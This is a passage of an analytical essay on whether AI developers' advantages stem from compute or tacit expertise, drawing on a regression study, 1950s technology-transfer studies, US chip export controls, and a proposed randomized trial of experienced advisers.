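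The study's figures for OpenAI are estimates by LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks models. For GPT-4.5, the study uses 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10^27). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, around 40% of its maximum at the usual precision, the total was between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The study's figure would then be 7 to 32 times too high, which may be why GPT-4.5 seems inefficient for an OpenAI model.

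Correcting DeepSeek's figures would shrink OpenAI's advantage, and correcting OpenAI's would increase it. The two errors could be similar in size, so it is unclear which way correcting both would move it.

The regression leaves out experiment compute, so it counts anything a company gains from extra trial runs as secret sauce. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing it probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion.

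### What happened after March 2025

The data end just as reasoning models were coming to dominate the frontier. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute the models use while answering. Adding them back left the shares of variation unchanged but reduced the estimated dependence of frontier progress on scale.

The regression could fit later models badly, as GPT-5 shows. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about a sixtieth of the study's figure for GPT-4.5. With everything else equal, the regression would predict a fall in score from 85% to about 57%, but GPT-5 scored 89.8% in CAISI's tests. The inflated figure for GPT-4.5 explains part of this gap, but reasoning must also have contributed a good deal. The study also leaves out R1, so its estimate of DeepSeek's effect doesn't reflect the company's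 best-known success.

No later study seems to have used newer models to repeat the comparison of developers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates of how fast efficiency is improving, but the result is a rate for the whole field. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a fall in the compute needed for a given score could come from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs, so the same difficulty arises at the level of the industry.

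### Data that would improve the method

Some of the problems would be fairly easy to fix. Anyone repeating the study could count active parameters, include the compute used to train parent models, and give closed models a range of compute instead of a single figure. Publishing margins of error for the differences between developers would also help, since most readers want to know those differences. A held-out benchmark would reduce the advantage of practising on public tests.

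Other data would have to come from the developers: how much compute they spent on experiments, how much of their training data came from other companies' models, and how long their models think when answering. Chinese developers with stock-market filings might be able to disclose some of this, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to publish it.

Adding more models from each company would help least among the largest models, where the question matters most, because there are few to add. One of Epoch AI's lists has only 33 publicly disclosed models, from all developers, that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Detecting a twofold advantage would take about forty comparable models from each developer, and the leading developers may never release that many.

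Following each company over time might be a better use of the same models. Mertens and colleagues give each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, which can't show whether a company learned. A new regression could add the number of large training runs a company had completed before each model. If efficiency rose with that number, after controlling for date, compute, data and teacher models, this would be evidence that companies learn from experience. The estimate would also need to account for new recruits, because companies training larger models are usually hiring too.

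## Natural experiments that separate equipment from training

Economists who study factories also find it hard to separate equipment from skill, because new machines tend to arrive with people who teach the staff to use them. Michela Giorcelli, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied two 1950s programmes in which outside events separated the machines from the teaching.

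### Soviet machinery with and without Soviet teachers

*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 Chinese steel plants that the Soviet Union had agreed to help build as copies of its own. Each was supposed to receive Soviet machinery and blueprints, and Soviet experts were to spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians. Factory fires, floods and railway accidents delayed the machinery. The experts were also late, partly because they first had to learn to run the new machines. The plants used old Chinese equipment while they waited. In July 1960, as the two countries' alliance broke down, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither.

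Luck played a large part in which plants received new equipment and training. Plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan, which kept its old equipment. Soviet experts trained workers in Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. A researcher who visited in the early 1960s found Baotou making high-quality steel. Workers in Tangshan had the same modern furnace but were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of steel.

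| Years after the transfer | Output with machinery only, compared with neither | Output with machinery and training, compared with machinery only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No clear difference | +7.9% |
| 7 | +12.0% | – |
| 20 | Advantage fading out | +19.1% |
| 40 | No clear difference | +48.7% |

The trained plants produced more with about the same number of workers and the same amounts of coke and iron. For example, Soviet experts had taught them a sampling method that cut the time to check the chemistry of molten metal from 50 minutes to two. The advantage kept growing long after the experts left, and this seems to be mainly because trained plants were much more likely to adopt continuous casting when it made the Soviet machinery obsolete in the late 1960s. Plants that received only machinery were no more likely to adopt it than plants that received nothing.

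Giorcelli and Li found that the three groups of plants had similar output, productivity and staff before the transfers, and that their output had been following similar trends, which suggests the government did not steer help to the most promising plants. They also found no sign that it later gave the trained plants more inputs or loans. Managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate, but the study uses internal reports that others in the industry checked. A more serious limit is that the 304 plants belonged to only 20 industrial clusters, and plants in the same cluster may have been affected by the same events. The study therefore has less independent evidence than 304 plants would suggest, though Giorcelli and Li allow for this in their margins of error.

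The extra effect of training is closer to tacit skill than the know-how remainder is, because the machinery came with blueprints. It still isn't pure tacit skill, since the experts also taught mathematics, physics, chemistry and statistical quality control, much of which a good textbook could have supplied. No plant received training without machinery, so we can't tell from the study what training would have achieved alone.

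### American machines and American management in Italy

The Italian programme did include a group that received only training. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied small and medium-sized manufacturers that applied for American help under the Marshall Plan, the US aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. Firms could send managers on study trips to US companies, buy advanced American machines with subsidised loans, or do both. Gridium's *Training from the 1950s worth 3.3% a year*, a summary on a company blog, reports that 3,624 of 6,065 eligible firms applied: 809 for the trips, 1,190 for the machines and 1,625 for both.

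In 1952, after officials had reviewed the applications, the United States unexpectedly cut the budget and kept only one province in each of the five regions it had originally chosen. Giorcelli compared the firms that received help with firms elsewhere that had applied for the same help and lost it to the cut. The online appendix gives separate results for each year of entry, and the results for 1952 entrants are typical.

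| Help received | Productivity gain after 1 year | Productivity gain after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Management trips only | 15% | 49% |
| Machines only | 2% | 11% |
| Both | 22% | 87% |
| Both, if the separate gains simply combined | 18% | 66% |

*Gains over unsuccessful applicants for the same help, converted from the appendix's logarithms. The last row is arithmetic.*

Firms that sent their managers to America were also more likely to survive. *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*, an article Giorcelli wrote for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, reports that 90% of them were still in business after 15 years, compared with 68% of the firms that had wanted the trips and lost them. It also states that firms with only the machines were no better off in the long run. The appendix suggests instead that their gains stopped growing after about ten years,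 but that they kept a lead of around 11%. That is still a small return on machines that, according to an earlier draft of the study (Giorcelli 2016), could make the same output in less than half the time.

Firms that got both machines and management training gained more than the two separate effects combined, so the two kinds of help were complementary. The share of the 87% credited to training therefore depends on which of the two an analyst adds first. This complementarity is also the least secure of the Italian results. The budget cut decided which applicants got help, but firms chose what to apply for, and those that wanted both may have been more ambitious. Giorcelli compared similar firms across the groups to reduce this problem, but balance sheets don't measure ambition.

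The managers' training also covered much that has no counterpart in training a model, such as advertising and bonuses. It spread little to other firms. Microeconomic Insights points out that 88% of the managers who went on the trips were still at the same firm 15 years later. AI researchers change employers far more often, so an AI developer would probably lose a similar advantage sooner.

Neither study measures a lag in months, and a gain that is large for a factory might shorten an AI developer's lag only slightly. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer whose skill let it get 49% more out of its compute would gain less than two months. The true effect could be much larger, because a steel plant makes a known product while an AI developer has to discover how to make the next one. The studies are better evidence of how gains change over time. Untrained recipients benefited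 from better equipment, but that benefit stalled or faded, while the benefit of training kept growing for at least 15 years.

### Export controls as a shock to chips

Giorcelli could separate the effects of equipment and training because similar candidate firms received different help for reasons outside their control. Some received machines without training, and records covered the firms for decades. The closest parallel in AI is US control of chip exports to China, which changes a developer's equipment without directly changing what its staff know. Withheld models and staff departures affect other inputs.

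| Date | Change in US rules | What Nvidia could then sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrictions on the A100 and H100 | The A800 and H800, which have slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Restrictions on the A800 and H800 | The H20, a much slower chip |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Only what the US licensed |
| July 2025 | Promise to license the H20 | The H20 |
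| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | A limited number of H200s, to approved buyers |

Access to the H200 is the most interesting of these changes because it adds equipment. The H200 performs more than six times as many operations a second as the H20. Chinese developers that receive H200s should catch up after one training cycle if a lack of chips was holding them back, and should stay behind if they lacked skill.

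These predictions are too simple because a developer can be short of both. The formula used earlier implies that doubling a rival's chips saves 2.4 months at 30-fold growth in effective compute, whether or not its staff are skilled.

| What holds the rival back | Lag before | After its chips double | After the shortage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute shortage | 8.1 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 3.3-fold shortage, and missing skill that triples its compute needs | 8.1 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
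| Staff unable to make use of more chips | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

*Months, for invented rivals, with effective compute growing 30-fold a year.*

A modest increase in supply can therefore rule out only the extreme case in which extra chips are useless. To measure missing skill, an analyst needs to see how much of the lag remains once the rival has as much compute as the leader. A limited reopening of H200 sales is unlikely to close the compute gap, particularly as US developers are also buying newer chips.

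The analyst should count time from when the chips start running, which may be long after Washington announces a new rule, especially as the Chinese government can also discourage purchases. Half a year is a reasonable minimum wait, since xAI released the Grok 3 beta about five months after launching its Colossus cluster. But after two years, the rival's staff will have learned from using the new chips, and some of the improvement will be due to skill. The effects of equipment and skill stayed separate for much longer in China's steel plants, which had little access to foreign expertise for almost two decades after 1960.

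### Why the chip rules are a leaky test

Tighter chip controls have a weaker effect at first because a developer keeps the chips it already has, but the effect should become visible over time. If a ban froze a rival's training compute while the leader's grew fivefold a year, the rival would fall almost six months further behind each year, assuming the leader's effective compute, which also counts better methods, grew 30-fold a year. The Chinese lag has not grown like that since 2023. Either the controls fell far short of freezing Chinese compute, or distillation and better methods made up for the loss.

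The effect of a chip ban may be small partly because buyers who expect it stock up beforehand. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, fourteen months after the United States moved to ban sales of H800 chips to China, and reported that it had trained the model on H800s. October 2023 therefore can't be treated as the date when DeepSeek lost its H800s. Anticipation can also exaggerate the effect of lifting a ban. If a developer postpones its next big training run because better chips are coming, its lag grows before they arrive and then shrinks by more than the chips alone would explain.

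Smuggling makes it harder to know how many chips a developer started with. Suppose a company officially has 50,000 chips and legally buys another 50,000. Its supply seems to have doubled, which should save it 2.4 months. If it already had another 50,000 smuggled chips, its supply grew by only half, which saves 1.4 months. An analyst who didn't know about the smuggled chips would see the company catch up by a month less than expected and might blame its staff for the difference.

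Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, and export rules have restricted this much less than shipments to China. If a company already trains its models in Malaysia, for example, permission to import H200s may save it money without adding much compute. A company that can't rent abroad gains far more compute. Comparing the two kinds of company could be useful, but those with foreign data centres also tend to be larger and richer, and either kind may use new chips to serve customers instead of training models.

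The most difficult problem is that there are so few developers. US rules affect every Chinese developer at once, and US developers make a poor comparison group because they differ in so many other ways. The best comparison would be between Chinese developers that get H200s and similar ones that don't, but only perhaps eight developers are at or near the Chinese frontier. The lags of xAI and Alibaba in the previous sections varied from release to release with a standard deviation of about two months. With that much variation and four developers in each group, researchers would need an effect of about four months to have a good chance of detecting it. They would probably miss the expected effect of 2.4 months.

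Governments don't choose at random either. A developer that obtains a licence may have better political connections, and the United States may tighten its rules because Chinese models have improved. It restricted the H20 three months after DeepSeek released R1. A delay with an accidental cause, like the fire in which Taiyuan lost its furnace, would be more informative. Examples would be a fire at a data centre, or a shipment stuck in customs for half a year while a similar company's order went through.

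Kimi K3 alone is weak evidence that better chips reduced the Chinese lag. It cut the lag by almost three months in July 2026, about six months after the United States began to consider licences for the H200. Six months is roughly the length of one training cycle, but the dates don't show whether Moonshot had received any H200s, and the copying that Anthropic alleges could also have helped.

### A controlled trial of experienced advice

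An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would recruit teams of engineers who have never trained a large model, pair the teams by ability, and randomly assign an experienced adviser to one team in each pair. All the teams would have the same chips, data, code, written instructions and AI coding assistants. The assistants need to be the same because they can also give advice about a failed run. Each team would then try to reach a fixed score on a held-out benchmark, and the researchers would record how many days and how much compute it needed.

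The other team in each pair should also have an adviser, someone equally able who has never worked on a large training run. Otherwise the trial would also measure the benefit of adding an able person. Advisers from OpenAI or Anthropic would bring secrets and be bound by confidentiality agreements. People who worked on a fully open model such as Olmo would be easier to use, since their project has published its methods. But they have less experience with the largest runs, so the trial might underestimate what staff from the leading labs could contribute.

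A third group of teams could receive written notes from earlier advice sessions instead of an adviser. If these teams did as well as the advised ones, the advice would have been knowledge that could be written down but hadn't been. If they did much worse, the difference would measure tacit skill better than any comparison of companies can.

The number of teams needed depends on how much they vary:

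teams per group = 2 × (2.8 × σ ÷ δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log of the compute that teams use, and δ is the log of the saving the trial is meant to detect. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If teams' compute use typically differs by a factor of two, the trial needs 16 teams per group to detect a twofold saving and 46 to detect a 1.5-fold saving. Good pairing could reduce these numbers considerably.

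| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 20 runs of 10^21 FLOP per team, at $2.50 per chip-hour | $1.1 million |
| Engineers | Four per team for three months, at $200,000 a year | $6.4 million |
| Experienced advisers | One day a week with each of 16 teams, at $1 million a year | $0.8 million |
| Other advisers | The same time, at $200,000 a year | $0.2 million |

*Illustrative costs for two groups of 16 teams, assuming each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second.*

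The trial would cost about $8.5 million, which is expensive for a university but cheap for a government that is basing its export policy on assumptions about what holds rivals back. The engineers would cost far more than the chips. Each run would use enough compute to train a model with 3 billion parameters on about 55 billion tokens. If the runs were a hundred times larger, compute alone would cost about $110 million. At 10^25 FLOP per run, which is less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, compute would cost about $11 billion.

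The affordable version would therefore miss many of the problems for which experience may matter most. A small run uses few chips, so one seldom breaks during the run, and the run ends before a slow fault can do much damage. Researchers could repeat the trial at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP to see whether advice helps more in larger runs. If an adviser saved a factor of 1.2, then 1.5, then 2, they would have good reason to expect a larger effect at the frontier. But a trend across three small sizes can't establish how large the effect is in a run thousands of times bigger.

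Researchers could study large runs more cheaply by testing engineers' judgement separately. Developers could supply loss curves from old runs, cut off when something began to look wrong. Experienced and inexperienced engineers would decide whether to continue, change a setting or restart from a saved copy. The developer would need to have tried more than one option on some runs, since otherwise nobody would know the right answer. Hundreds of engineers could take the test. Researchers could then estimate how much compute the better decisions would have saved, although they would miss any skill in noticing the problem.

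Even a well-run trial might underestimate the value of experience, because an adviser can't pass on everything in three months. Soviet experts, by comparison, were supposed to spend about three years in each steel plant. Adding a few teams made up only of experienced engineers would help. If those teams needed a third of the compute that novices used, while advised novices needed two-thirds, most of the experienced teams' advantage would come from things the advisers couldn't teach in three months. But the experienced teams might also be more talented, so this comparison would be less reliable than the randomized one.
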